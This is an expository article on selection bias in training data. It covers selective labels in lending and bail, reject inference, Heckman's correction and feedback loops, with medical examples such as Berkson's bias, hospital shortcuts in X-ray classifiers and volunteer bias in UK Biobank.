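Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have identical records. The loan officer also reads their references, which the bank doesn't store. Half of the applicants have a good reference, and 5 percent of them would default on a loan. The other half lack one, and 25 percent of them would default, so the rate for all 1,000 would be 15 percent. The officer accepts only the 500 with a good reference, and 25 of them default. A model trained on these 500 loans therefore learns that people with this record default 5 percent of the time.

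Testing the model on held-out loans would confirm the 5 percent, because those loans went to the same kind of people. Weighting doesn't help either, because all the applicants have the same record and so get the same weight, which leaves the average at 5 percent. The records also show no lack of overlap, since the bank accepted half of the people with this record.

The estimate is correct for applicants the officer would accept, so the model does no harm if the officer keeps screening people first. But if the bank replaces the officer with the model and accepts all 1,000, it will expect 50 defaults and get 150.

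Without further assumptions, the bank knows only that the true rate is between 2.5 percent (if no rejected applicant would have defaulted) and 52.5 percent (if all of them would have). *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) narrows such ranges by assuming a limit, Γ, on how far the odds of default can differ between accepted and rejected people with the same record. With Γ = 2, the rejected applicants' rate must be between 2.6 and 9.5 percent, which puts the overall rate between 3.8 and 7.3 percent. This range excludes the true rate because the odds in the example differ by a factor of 6.3. With Γ = 7, the range is 2.9 to 16 percent, which includes the true rate but is not much help in setting an interest rate. The bank can't determine Γ from the loan data, so it has to choose a value based on what it knows about its officers.

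De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that the standard corrections for selective labels can fail even if the records are complete. For example, a bank that never lends to people with a recent bankruptcy has no repayment data from them to weight. The researchers suggest finding cases that experts consistently reject and labelling them as bad outcomes. This fills the gap well if the experts are right, but if they all share a prejudice, the added labels will reflect it. The researchers also propose treating the consistent cases as a warning that a model trained on the remaining labels may be unreliable or discriminatory.

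### Guessing how rejected applicants would have behaved

Filling in labels for rejected applicants is an old practice in credit scoring, where it is known as reject inference. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, compare several versions:

- **Label every reject as a default.** This is correct only if the bank never turns away anyone who would have repaid.
- **Hard cutoff augmentation.** A model trained on accepted applicants scores the rejected ones, and the bank labels those above some predicted risk as defaults. The relation between records and repayment has to be the same in both groups, and any mistakes the model makes on the rejects become training labels for its successor.
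- **Parceling.** The bank sorts rejects into bands by predicted risk, takes the default rate of accepted applicants in each band, and raises it by a factor that an analyst chooses. A factor of five would give the right answer for the applicants without references, but nothing in the bank's data points to five.

If a scorecard (a model that scores loan applications) makes every decision and the lender keeps all of its inputs, selection depends only on recorded facts. This is no longer true when staff overrule the scorecard, for instance because they have seen a court judgment for debt that isn't among the inputs. It also stops being true if privacy rules later forbid the use of an input that an earlier scorecard relied on.

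Kozodoi and colleagues propose bias-aware self-learning, which labels only some of the rejects and is meant to improve predictions rather than remove all of the bias. They found that labelling every reject adds so many wrong labels that the scorecard gets worse. Their method discards the rejects least like the accepted applicants, because predictions for them are unreliable, and those most like them, because they add little. It then scores a random sample of the rest with a logistic regression and labels only those with extreme scores, adding more defaults than repayments because rejected applicants are riskier. A more powerful model, boosted decision trees, trains on the enlarged data, and the process repeats until the estimated performance stops improving.

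### Heckman's two-step correction

Heckman's correction, first applied to wages, tries to estimate the effect of the unrecorded facts. It uses two equations. The selection equation describes who gets in:

s = 1 if γ·z + u > 0, and s = 0 otherwise.

The outcome equation describes the result, for example the amount of money a borrower eventually repays:

y = β·x + v.

Here z and x are the recorded inputs that affect selection and outcome respectively, γ and β are their coefficients, and u and v stand for everything unrecorded. The method assumes that u and v are jointly normal with standard deviations 1 and σ and correlation ρ. If ρ is not zero, some unrecorded fact, such as a good reference, affects both the decision and the repayment.

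Someone with a poor record who was accepted anyway probably had something else in their favour. Among accepted people, the average of u is

λ(γ·z) = φ(γ·z) / Φ(γ·z),

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve at γ·z and Φ is the area to its left. Statisticians call λ the inverse Mills ratio. It is about 0.05 for accepted applicants whose records gave them a 98 percent chance of acceptance, 0.8 if the chance was 50 percent, and 2.4 if it was 2 percent. Since v is on average ρσ times u, the average outcome among accepted people is

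β·x + ρσ·λ(γ·z).

An ordinary regression on accepted applicants leaves out the λ term, and its estimate of β absorbs part of it. The correction puts the term back:

1. Fit the selection equation to all applicants, including the rejected ones, and compute λ for each accepted applicant.
2. Regress the outcomes of accepted applicants on x and λ together. The coefficient of λ estimates ρσ, and the estimate of β no longer contains the selection effect. Predictions for new applicants use β·x alone.

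In practice, z has to include at least one variable that affects selection but not the outcome. If z and x are the same, λ is a gently curved function of inputs already in the regression, so its effect is hard to separate from theirs. The result then depends on whether the normal curve has exactly the right shape. A suitable variable might be the strictness of the officer who happened to handle the application. Applicants with the same record but officers of different strictness have different values of λ, and the difference in their average repayments reveals ρσ. For the 1,000 applicants with identical records and a single officer, λ doesn't vary, so the correction can do nothing.

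Classification causes another difficulty, because the λ term is correct for a linear equation with a continuous outcome but would have a different form in a logistic regression. *Inference on High Dimensional Selective Labeling Models* (2024) notes that econometric corrections usually deal with continuous outcomes. In *A Robust Classifier under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias*, Mai, Du and colleagues (2023) start instead from a method by Greene that fits both equations at once by averaging over possible values of the unrecorded part. They point out that rejected cases contribute nothing directly to its estimate of β. Their own method, BiasCorr, gives these cases a predicted label and an estimated degree of selection, and they prove that, depending on how many labels are missing, this lowers the bias of the function that training minimizes. But the predicted labels come from a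 classifier trained on accepted cases, which in the loan example would predict repayment for every rejected applicant.

### The most lenient judge

Judges differ in how many defendants they release, and many courts assign cases to judges almost at random. Lakkaraju and colleagues used this to test a model without guessing any labels. Their method, contraction, starts with the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.

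Suppose this judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 900 people, of whom 180 fail to return. A stricter judge hears 1,000 similar cases and releases 800, of whom 140 fail to return. To compare a model with the stricter judge, the researcher proceeds as follows:

1. Take the 900 defendants whom the lenient judge released. All of their outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk and remove the riskiest 100, as if the model had jailed them.
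3. Count the failures among the remaining 800. If 60 of the 100 people removed had failed to return, 120 failures remain, or 20 fewer than under the stricter judge.

The comparison is fair only if the two judges receive similar defendants. It also tests the lenient judge and the model together, because the 100 people the judge jailed stay in jail. A model working alone might have released some of them, and nobody knows what they would have done. The method can't test any policy that releases more than 90 percent of defendants, and its estimates are noisy if the most lenient judge heard few cases.

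### The New York bail study

In 2018 Kleinberg and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind, using records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. They trained a model on the released defendants and simulated letting it decide whom to jail. In the simulations, the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 percent while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in crime. "Crime" here mainly means failing to return to court, but every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the model could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

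Such a simulation releases some people whom judges had jailed, so it has to assume how they would have behaved. If it assumes they would have behaved like released defendants with the same record, it may repeat the bank's mistake with the references. A judge may have jailed someone for being drunk or threatening, which isn't in the model's data. Kleinberg and colleagues used the near-random assignment of cases to judges, among other methods, to check how much this mattered. The check is strongest for policies that jail more people than the most lenient judges do, so it gives less support to the largest reductions in jailing.

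Later evidence suggests that judges' unrecorded knowledge usually helps little. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could overrule an algorithm and found that 90 percent of them made worse decisions than the algorithm when they did. This makes the simulated gains more believable, though the evidence comes from a different setting, and the remaining judges may well have known something useful.

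Two objections are unrelated to missing labels. First, a judge may care about more than the risk of flight or crime, such as whether a defendant would lose a job or has children to look after, so a model can look better only because its goal is narrower. Second, the simulation assumes that the model's decisions take effect, while in real courts judges receive recommendations and make the decisions themselves. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a lenient recommendation increased lenient bail decisions by 50 percent in marginal cases, and suggests that judges felt freer to be lenient when they could blame the algorithm for a visible mistake. A model's effect in practice therefore depends on which recommendations judges follow.

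*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the best combinations of fairness and accuracy that an algorithm can achieve. If the judge saw facts outside the record, bail data give only a range of possible values for these combinations. Exact values require overlap and a record that accounts for the judge's decisions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) describes work by Ben-Michael and colleagues that gives current rules of thumb a more rigorous basis and applies the resulting methods to a real criminal justice setting.

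### Learning from officers who disagree

Contraction evaluates an existing model, whereas *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) uses differences between decision-makers to train a new one. The paper treats the assignment of a case to an officer as an instrumental variable, which changes the decision but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome. Heckman's correction needs the same kind of variable, but Chen and colleagues' method doesn't assume linear equations or normal distributions.

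If Z identifies the officer, they estimate the default rate for applicants with record x as

Cov(s·y, Z | x) / Cov(s, Z | x).

For two officers who each see 1,000 applicants, the estimate is the difference between their numbers of defaults divided by the difference between their numbers of loans. Suppose the more lenient officer accepts 90 percent of applicants with a good reference and 50 percent of those without, while the stricter one accepts 60 and 20 percent. The lenient officer makes 700 loans with 85 defaults, and the stricter officer makes 400 with 40. The estimate is 45/300, or 15 percent, which is correct.

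The formula works here because leniency adds the same 30 points to both groups' chances of acceptance. Now suppose the stricter officer accepts only the 500 people with a reference, as in the original example, and the lenient officer accepts those 500 and another 300 without one. The stricter officer has 25 defaults and the lenient officer has 100, so the estimate is 75/300, or 25 percent, which is the default rate of the 300 extra people, not of all applicants. Exact estimates require a condition on how officers use unrecorded facts, and Chen and colleagues think this condition is often implausible.

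They therefore also derive a range that doesn't need the condition. The default rate is at least the share of an officer's applicants known to have defaulted, and at most that share plus the share rejected. This gives 2.5 to 52.5 percent for the stricter officer and 10 to 30 percent for the lenient one. Both officers see the same kind of applicants, so the narrower range applies to both groups. It includes the true rate of 15 percent and rules out the 5 percent that a model would learn from the stricter officer's loans.

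Chen and colleagues' classifier minimizes the worst error rate that such ranges allow. They tested it on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. They invented ten officers who accepted or rejected people partly because of a hidden variable related to repayment, then deleted the labels of the rejected cases. Weighting on recorded features did no better than ignoring the problem. Training on the ranges did better than both, and its advantage grew as the hidden variable mattered more. It even beat the exact formula when the formula's condition held, perhaps because dividing one estimated covariance by another is unstable. However, the officers were simulated and differed in strictness in a simple, orderly way.

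### Loans approved at random

Most studies of reject inference test their models on accepted applicants, so the test has the same bias as the training data. Kozodoi and colleagues were a rare exception because they had data on 1,967 small loans in Spain that Monedo, an online lender, had approved at random, including loans to people it would normally have refused. Of the randomly approved loans, 66 percent went bad, meaning the borrower was behind on payments for at least three consecutive months. Only 39 percent of the 39,579 loans that Monedo had approved in the usual way went bad.

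Monedo had historically accepted 20 to 40 percent of applicants. If the random loans represent all applicants, then 73 to 84 percent of the people it rejected would have been bad borrowers. The scorecard was therefore useful, but labelling every reject as a default would mislabel 16 to 27 percent of them.

The table shows how boosted trees and other models, trained after different corrections, performed on the random loans. The last column is the share of bad loans among applicants the scorecard would accept, averaged over acceptance rates of 20 to 40 percent.

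| Correction in training | AUC | Bad loans among accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None (ignore rejects) | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Label every reject as a default | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Bivariate probit (Heckman's model for yes-or-no outcomes) | 0.744 | 30.2% |
| Two-step Heckman with boosted trees | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Hard cutoff augmentation | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
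| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Bias-aware self-learning prevented about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, and most of the other methods made hardly any difference. Heckman's model may have failed because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which left few unrecorded facts to correct for. In simulations, Kozodoi and colleagues let a hidden feature override some of the scorecard's decisions. Heckman's model did very badly with no overrides, but did best once the feature overrode more than a fifth of the decisions. A lender whose officers often overrule the scorecard might therefore rank the methods differently.

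Correcting the performance estimate worked much better than correcting the training. Kozodoi and colleagues first estimated a scorecard's AUC from accepted applicants alone, with a typical error of 0.12. Reweighting those applicants didn't improve the estimate. They then added the rejects to the test set, gave each one a random label according to the risk predicted by an earlier scorecard, and averaged the AUC over many draws. The typical error fell to 0.01. The typical error in estimating the share of bad loans among accepted applicants fell from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3.

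This method, called Bayesian evaluation, restores the right mix of records but can't supply unrecorded facts. In the example with the references, an earlier scorecard would assign the rejected applicants a 5 percent risk, and the evaluation would repeat the mistake. In the simulations, Bayesian evaluation also became less accurate when hidden features influenced approval, though it remained far better than testing on accepted applicants.

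Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that better training is worth $2.97 per loan and that better evaluation, used to choose how many applicants to accept, is worth $29.27. Both figures assume an average loan of $375 and a lender that loses half of what a defaulter owes. The evaluation figure looks wrong, because it equals 7.8 cents per dollar lent and they put the maximum gain from evaluation at 5.67 cents. Even that maximum is well above the 2.07 cents they give for training, so they are probably right that better evaluation is worth more.

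They don't report what the random loans cost, but their assumptions allow a rough estimate. At their average interest rate of 17.33 percent, a $375 loan should bring in $440. If 66 percent of borrowers default and the lender loses half of what they owe, it gets back $295 on average and loses $80 per loan. The whole sample would have cost about $158,000. A sample of 500 would cost $40,000 and still give the overall bad rate to within about four percentage points. These loan terms come from American statistics, so Monedo's real cost could have been quite different. A lender could reduce the cost further by approving the riskiest-looking applicants less often, with known probabilities, and weighting the results to correct for this.

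Some missing outcomes are recorded elsewhere. If a patient went to another hospital, for example, the first hospital can look for the other's records. Mansouri works out which outcomes to look for first to reduce uncertainty about a model's average loss on its worst cases. A case has priority if its label is very uncertain, if the model's loss would be much larger with one label than with the other, and if the record is cheap to obtain. In tests on loans whose known outcomes Mansouri had hidden, recovering about 16 percent of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61 percent of the uncertainty that the missing labels caused. Recovering the same number at random removed 16 percent, though a random sample has the advantage of giving an unbiased estimate without any assumption about Γ. Neither approach can recover an outcome that never occurred, such as whether someone would have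 repaid a loan that nobody made.

### When a model chooses its own training data

Once a model makes the decisions, it also determines which labels are available for training its successor. Suppose 100 people from each of four groups apply to a bank for loans in every round, and the bank makes money on groups with a default rate below 15 percent. It starts with 20 trial loans per group. By chance, four borrowers in group B default instead of the expected two, and two in group D default instead of the expected five. In each round, the bank lends to every group with an estimated default rate below 15 percent, then updates its estimates using all the loans so far. For simplicity, each group defaults at exactly its true rate after the trial.

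| Group | True default rate | Estimate after trial | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| B | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| C | 12% | 10% | 11.7% | 11.8% | 11.9% |
| D | 25% | 10% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The bank lends to group D in round 1, discovers its mistake and stops. It never lends to group B, so it never discovers that B is a better risk than C. Lending corrects estimates that are too optimistic, but estimates that are too pessimistic can last forever because they keep the bank from lending. The bank can't detect this problem from its own figures, because the default rate on its loans falls from 14 percent in round 1 to 8.5 percent in round 2 and stays there. Bad luck like group B's is not rare. If the true default rate is 10 percent, four or more of 20 borrowers default 13 percent of the time.

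If the bank made ten loans a round to randomly chosen people in each rejected group, its estimate for group B would fall to 16.7, 15 and then 14 percent, and it would accept B from round 4 on. But it would also have two or three defaults a round in group D.

Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a longer loop, in which a lender retrained its scorecard on accepted applicants 500 times. Tests on accepted applicants suggested that about 1.4 percent of the loans it approved would go bad, but the true figure for new applicants was about 21 percent. Training on accepted applicants also made the scorecard itself worse, and the share of its approved loans that went bad was on average six percentage points higher than for a scorecard trained on everybody's outcomes. The lender's scorecard improved as the data grew, but the gap never closed. Bias-aware self-learning recovered about a quarter of the loss.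 In this simulation it helped only when the lender accepted fewer than 20 percent of applicants, since a lender that accepts more people has less bias to correct.

Retraining on accepted applicants can lead as far from the right model as the model family allows. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove this in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* with a population that never changes. Everybody would repay, and 90 percent of people are of one type and 10 percent of another. The model has a single coefficient between 0 and some maximum B. Raising the coefficient raises the predicted chance of repayment for the smaller group and lowers it for the larger one. If everyone's outcomes were observed, the best value would be 0. But any model with a positive coefficient accepts only the smaller group, all of whom repay, so retraining pushes the coefficient up to B. The example is artificial,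 because the model cannot predict correctly for both groups, but it shows that retraining can fail even without randomness or a changing population.

Valdrighi and colleagues suggest keeping the rejected applicants in the training data and giving each of them a range of plausible repayment rates instead of a label. The model then minimizes a loss close to the worst that these ranges allow. For logistic regression, they prove that after one round of retraining, the distance from the model trained on all the labels is at most proportional to the average of

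(1 − s) · (u(x) − l(x)),

where l(x) and u(x) are the ends of the range for an applicant with record x. If the bank rejects 40 percent of applicants and knows their repayment rates to within 10 points, the average is 0.04. If it knows nothing about them, the average is 0.4. In lending experiments, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every label. The bank can narrow the ranges with data from earlier rounds in which it accepted similar people, provided that repayment rates haven't changed too much since.

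The loop also makes unfairness hard to detect. A lender may want applicants who would repay to have the same chance of a loan in every group. If it checks this only among accepted applicants, the chance is 100 percent in every group by definition, even if it refuses most of the good borrowers in one of them. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) therefore combines the known labels of accepted applicants with predicted labels for the rest. This measure can reveal a difference between the groups, but its accuracy depends on the predictions for people the lender has never lent to.

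## Patients and volunteers in medical training data

A patient enters a medical dataset only after several steps, compared with one decision for a loan applicant entering a bank's data. The person first has to fall ill, or feel ill enough to seek help. Money, insurance, language and distance then affect which hospital they reach, if any. A doctor has to order the test that supplies the label, so, as with loans, an earlier decision leaves some outcomes unknown. Research studies also have entry rules, such as an age limit, and patients must agree to take part.

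Small differences compound over these steps. If people without a car are 80 percent as likely as everyone else to get through each of five steps, they are about a third as likely to end up in the data (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). An age limit can also keep some patients out of the data entirely.

The harm from non-random training data can be hard to foresee. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) gives the example of the Epic Sepsis Model, a commercial program that predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers trained it on data from three healthcare systems. Hospitals across the United States adopted it, but critics later found that it generalized poorly.

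### Correlations created by selection

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, and asthma and gallstones each affect 10 percent of them. The two conditions are unrelated, so 10 percent of the people with asthma have gallstones, and so do 10 percent of the people without asthma. Having only one of the conditions puts 20 percent of people in hospital, and having both puts 36 percent there. Of the people with neither, 1 percent are in hospital for other reasons.

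| | Gallstones | No gallstones |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 100 people, 36 in hospital | 900 people, 180 in hospital |
| No asthma | 900 people, 180 in hospital | 8,100 people, 81 in hospital |

In the hospital, 17 percent of the patients with asthma have gallstones (36 of 216), compared with 69 percent of those without asthma (180 of 261). A patient who isn't in hospital because of asthma is likely to be there because of gallstones. Joseph Berkson described this effect in hospital data in 1946, and epidemiologists call it Berkson's bias. They call a common effect of two traits, such as being in hospital, a collider.

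A classifier trained on the hospital's records would predict gallstones for everyone without asthma. This rule is right for 75 percent of the hospital's patients, including those in a held-out test set, but for only 18 percent of the town. Selection depends on both the input and the label, so weighting the patients to match the town's asthma rate would not help. Researchers could correct the data only if they knew the admission probability for each of the four combinations of asthma and gallstone status.

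Selection on a common effect doesn't always create a correlation. The odds ratio between two conditions in the sample equals the true odds ratio times

(p₁₁ · p₀₀) / (p₁₀ · p₀₁),

where p₁₁ is the chance of selection for someone with both conditions, p₀₀ for someone with neither, and p₁₀ and p₀₁ for someone with only one. In the example this factor is (0.36 × 0.01) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 0.09. If the chances were 1 percent with neither condition, 5 percent with one and 25 percent with both, the factor would be 1, and the conditions would be as unrelated in the hospital as in the town.

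### Pneumonia detectors that recognised the hospital

Pooling data from several hospitals can create a correlation between the label and the hospital. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues studied this in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), using 158,323 chest X-rays from three sources. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, but in 1.2 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0 percent of those from a network in Indiana.

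They trained image-classifying neural networks on NIH data, on Mount Sinai data, and on both combined, and used the Indiana data only for testing. The table gives each network's AUC.

| Training data | NIH test set | Mount Sinai test set | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

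The network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set but no more than 0.805 on either hospital alone. The pooled score can be higher because AUC measures how often a model ranks an image with pneumonia above one without. About 73 percent of these pairs in the pooled data match a pneumonia image from Mount Sinai with a pneumonia-free image from NIH, so recognising the hospital is enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the images and scored each one by its hospital's pneumonia rate reached an AUC of 0.861.

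A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for more than 99.9 percent of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place on the patient to mark left or right, but the network could identify the hospital without it. On average, 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95 percent certainty.

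To test whether the networks used this information, Zech and colleagues assembled five groups, each with 10,000 patients from NIH and 10,000 from Mount Sinai. In every group, 5 percent of patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia rate at NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC, pooled test set | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
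| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The score on the pooled test set rose as the hospital became more predictive of the label. The Indiana scores fell, but they are less certain, because Indiana had only 39 images with pneumonia and each score has a margin of error of about 0.09. In the first experiment, the network trained on both hospitals scored highest of the three in Indiana. The evidence that the shortcut inflated the test score is therefore much stronger than the evidence that pooling made the network worse.

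Selection explains only part of the difference in pneumonia rates. Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners used for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. But Zech and colleagues also labelled the Mount Sinai images more liberally, counting a case as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

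The problem also occurs within a single hospital. Another network identified whether portable scans came from Mount Sinai's wards or its emergency department, with no errors in 6,254 test images. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 percent) than in the emergency department (32.8 percent).

Testing a classifier at other hospitals can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a network could learn to detect the tube instead of the collapse. It would do well on X-rays of treated patients at any hospital but fail on new patients in the emergency department, who need the diagnosis most.

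### COVID-19 detectors and their sources

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers often got X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of other people from another. The source then predicts the label perfectly. Weighting can't correct this, because neither source includes both infected and uninfected people.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) investigated what models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays had learned. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, they built a model representative of those in dozens of published studies, made hundreds of variants, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. The models performed worse on images from new sources.

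To look for the cause, they then made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but sometimes arrows, text or the corners of the image. Swapping the text markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays changed the predictions. The team also used a generative network to make negative images look positive and vice versa, and the altered images usually fooled the detectors. The last two tests are stronger evidence than the maps because they measure the effect of changing the image.

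Changing the data had a much larger effect than changing the network architecture, which made little difference. DeGrave and colleagues recommend that every participating hospital contribute both infected and uninfected patients. This restores overlap, but infection rates must also be similar across hospitals. Otherwise, the hospital will still help to predict the label, as it did for pneumonia.

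Another possible remedy is to remove everything outside the lungs before classifying the image, as Bassi and Attux's detector does in *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*. The detector relied on areas that radiologists also consider important, but Bassi and Attux still found signs of dataset bias. This is consistent with the pneumonia study, in which most regions of an X-ray revealed its source.

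Later researchers have developed ways to check a dataset before anyone trains a diagnostic model on it. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that each detect one kind of shortcut, such as differences in sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate infected from uninfected patients, the shortcut is present. The method found both of these shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public collection compiled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections curated by medical professionals. Two of those three combine data from several institutions, so pooling data doesn't always introduce these shortcuts. The three collections could still contain other kinds of shortcuts.

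### Case-control studies and the true disease rate

Medical researchers also deliberately select on the label. If a disease affects 2 percent of people, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 20 patients, too few to learn much from. In a case-control study, researchers therefore recruit people with the disease (cases) separately from people without it (controls), often in equal numbers.

A classifier trained on such a sample greatly overestimates the risk in the general population. Bayes' rule gives the correction:

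true odds = predicted odds × [π / (1 − π)] / [q / (1 − q)],

where π is the disease rate in the population and q is the share of cases in the sample. Suppose π is 0.02, q is 0.5, and the classifier gives someone an 80 percent probability of disease. The predicted odds are 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying by 0.02/0.98 gives true odds of 0.082, which is a probability of 7.5 percent.

The correction divides everyone's odds by the same number, here 49, so it changes neither the ranking of patients nor the AUC. In logistic regression, it subtracts ln 49, or about 3.9, from the constant β₀. Krautenbacher, Theis and Fuchs (2017), in *Correcting Classifiers for Sample Selection Bias in Two-Phase Case-Control Studies*, note that the other coefficients need no correction in large samples if the model is well-specified.

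The formula assumes that the cases are typical of everyone with the disease and the controls typical of everyone without it. This assumption can fail when the controls come from other wards of the same hospital. In the example with asthma and gallstones, 69 percent of the patients without gallstones have asthma, compared with 10 percent of the people without gallstones in the town.

When a risk factor is rare as well as the disease, researchers can use a two-phase case-control study, which selects people on both. Krautenbacher and colleagues give an example with 30,000 people. Of the 7,500 exposed to a risk factor, 16 percent have the disease, compared with 11 percent of the other 22,500. The researchers select 500 people from each of the four combinations of exposure and disease, so the disease rate in the sample is 50 percent in both the exposed and unexposed groups, and the relation disappears.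 In the hospital example, selection had the opposite effect and created a relation. Here the researchers know the exact selection probabilities, so they can correct for this by weighting each exposed case by 2.4 (1,200/500) and each unexposed control by 40.2 (20,100/500).

### Correcting a random forest

A random forest averages many decision trees, each grown on a random resample of the training data. Krautenbacher and colleagues compared six ways of using the weights with random forests and three other classifiers. They simulated populations of 100,000 people, drew two-phase samples, and measured the AUC on random test sets of 10,000. They repeated this 1,000 times for each of four input distributions.

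One method copies each person in proportion to their weight. Two others resample the data so that people with high weights appear more often. A fourth creates artificial people by averaging the features of similar real ones, and a fifth copies people and adds random noise to their features. The sixth, called parametric inverse-probability bagging, fits a normal distribution to the features in each of the four groups and draws new people from it.

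All six methods improved the average AUC of ordinary logistic regression by similar amounts, though two of the gains were not statistically significant when the features were normally distributed. For random forests, only the sixth method reliably did better than no correction. The other five made the forest worse when the features were normally distributed.

The same pattern appeared in a public hepatitis dataset with a million records. Krautenbacher and colleagues trained on 500 people from each combination of sex and survival and tested on 10,000 others. The sixth method significantly improved the random forest, the two resampling methods made no significant difference, and the other three made it significantly worse.

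The researchers suggest that copying people's records understates how much the features vary within each group, which affects a random forest more than logistic regression. This explanation is incomplete, because they designed the method with added noise to restore that variation, and it also failed. The sixth method, which is their own, assumes that the features are normally distributed. This was roughly true of the hepatitis data, but the method also worked in simulations where the features were far from normal. The study measured only the AUC, so it doesn't show which method gives accurate probabilities.

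### UK Biobank's volunteers

Between 2006 and 2010, UK Biobank, a health study, invited 9.2 million people aged 40 to 69 who lived near one of its 22 assessment centres. Only 5.5 percent took part, or about half a million people. *Reweighting UK Biobank corrects for pervasive selection bias due to volunteering* (van Alten, Domingue and colleagues, 2024) compared participants with people of the same ages and areas in the 2011 census, which had a response rate of 95 percent.

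| | Census | UK Biobank | UK Biobank, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age in 2011 | 55.9 | 59.5 | 56.2 |
| Reports poor health | 9.3% | 4.4% | 8.5% |
| Owns home | 73.6% | 89.9% | 75.3% |
| Has a degree or equivalent | 27.8% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| White | 88.8% | 94.6% | 89.3% |

UK Biobank volunteers were older than the people invited but half as likely to report poor health. Selection also changed the relationships between variables, including all 21 that van Alten and colleagues tested. In the census, people born before 1950 were about 5 percentage points more likely than younger people to report poor health. In UK Biobank, they were about half a percentage point less likely, presumably because older people in poor health seldom volunteered. A classifier trained on the volunteers to predict poor health from age would therefore wrongly rank older people as less likely to report it than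 younger people.

Van Alten and colleagues estimated each volunteer's chance of taking part from ten characteristics that the census had also recorded, such as education, region, home ownership and number of cars, and from pairs of these characteristics. Weighting each volunteer by the inverse of this chance removed, on average, 87 percent of the bias in associations between yes-or-no variables and 78 percent in associations between other variables.

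These figures somewhat overstate how well weighting works, because the weights were built from the same variables whose relations they were used to correct. When van Alten and colleagues left out both variables in a relation and recomputed the weights, the average reduction for the yes-or-no variables was 69 percent. The 69 percent figure is a better guide to how well weighting might work for variables the census doesn't record. Traits such as personality may also affect who volunteers, and the weights can account for them only through the ten recorded characteristics.

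Weighting reduced the effective sample size to about 157,000, or 32 percent of the original. It also changed some medical findings. Before weighting, people who did no physical activity had a death rate 34 percent higher than those who did more than 7.5 hours a week. After weighting, it was 103 percent higher. This shows that the result is sensitive to selection, but not that the weighted figure is right, because nobody has the true figure for the whole population. An earlier study by Stamatakis and colleagues, with weights based on a much smaller health survey, had found that weighting changed such associations only slightly.

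Genetic data can reveal volunteer bias without a comparison to a census. Men and women should carry the same gene variants equally often, except on the sex chromosomes. But *Correcting for volunteer bias in GWAS increases SNP effect sizes* describes earlier work in which variants on the other chromosomes appeared to predict a person's sex in UK Biobank and in data from the testing company 23andMe, but not in studies that required less active participation. No known biological mechanism could produce this, so some variants probably affect volunteering differently in men and women. Sex and genes would then both affect participation, just as asthma and gallstones both affected whether someone was in hospital.

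Some epidemiologists argue that a study of causes doesn't need a representative sample. If researchers randomly assign a treatment among volunteers, for example, volunteering can't create a relation between the treatment and the volunteers' earlier health. Van Alten and colleagues reply that the exposures in observational data, such as exercise, are usually related to people's other characteristics. Even a well-designed experiment may find an effect that differs in people who didn't volunteer. The case for representative data is stronger for classifiers, because they use any relation that helps prediction, whether or not it is causal.

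### An upper bound on the damage

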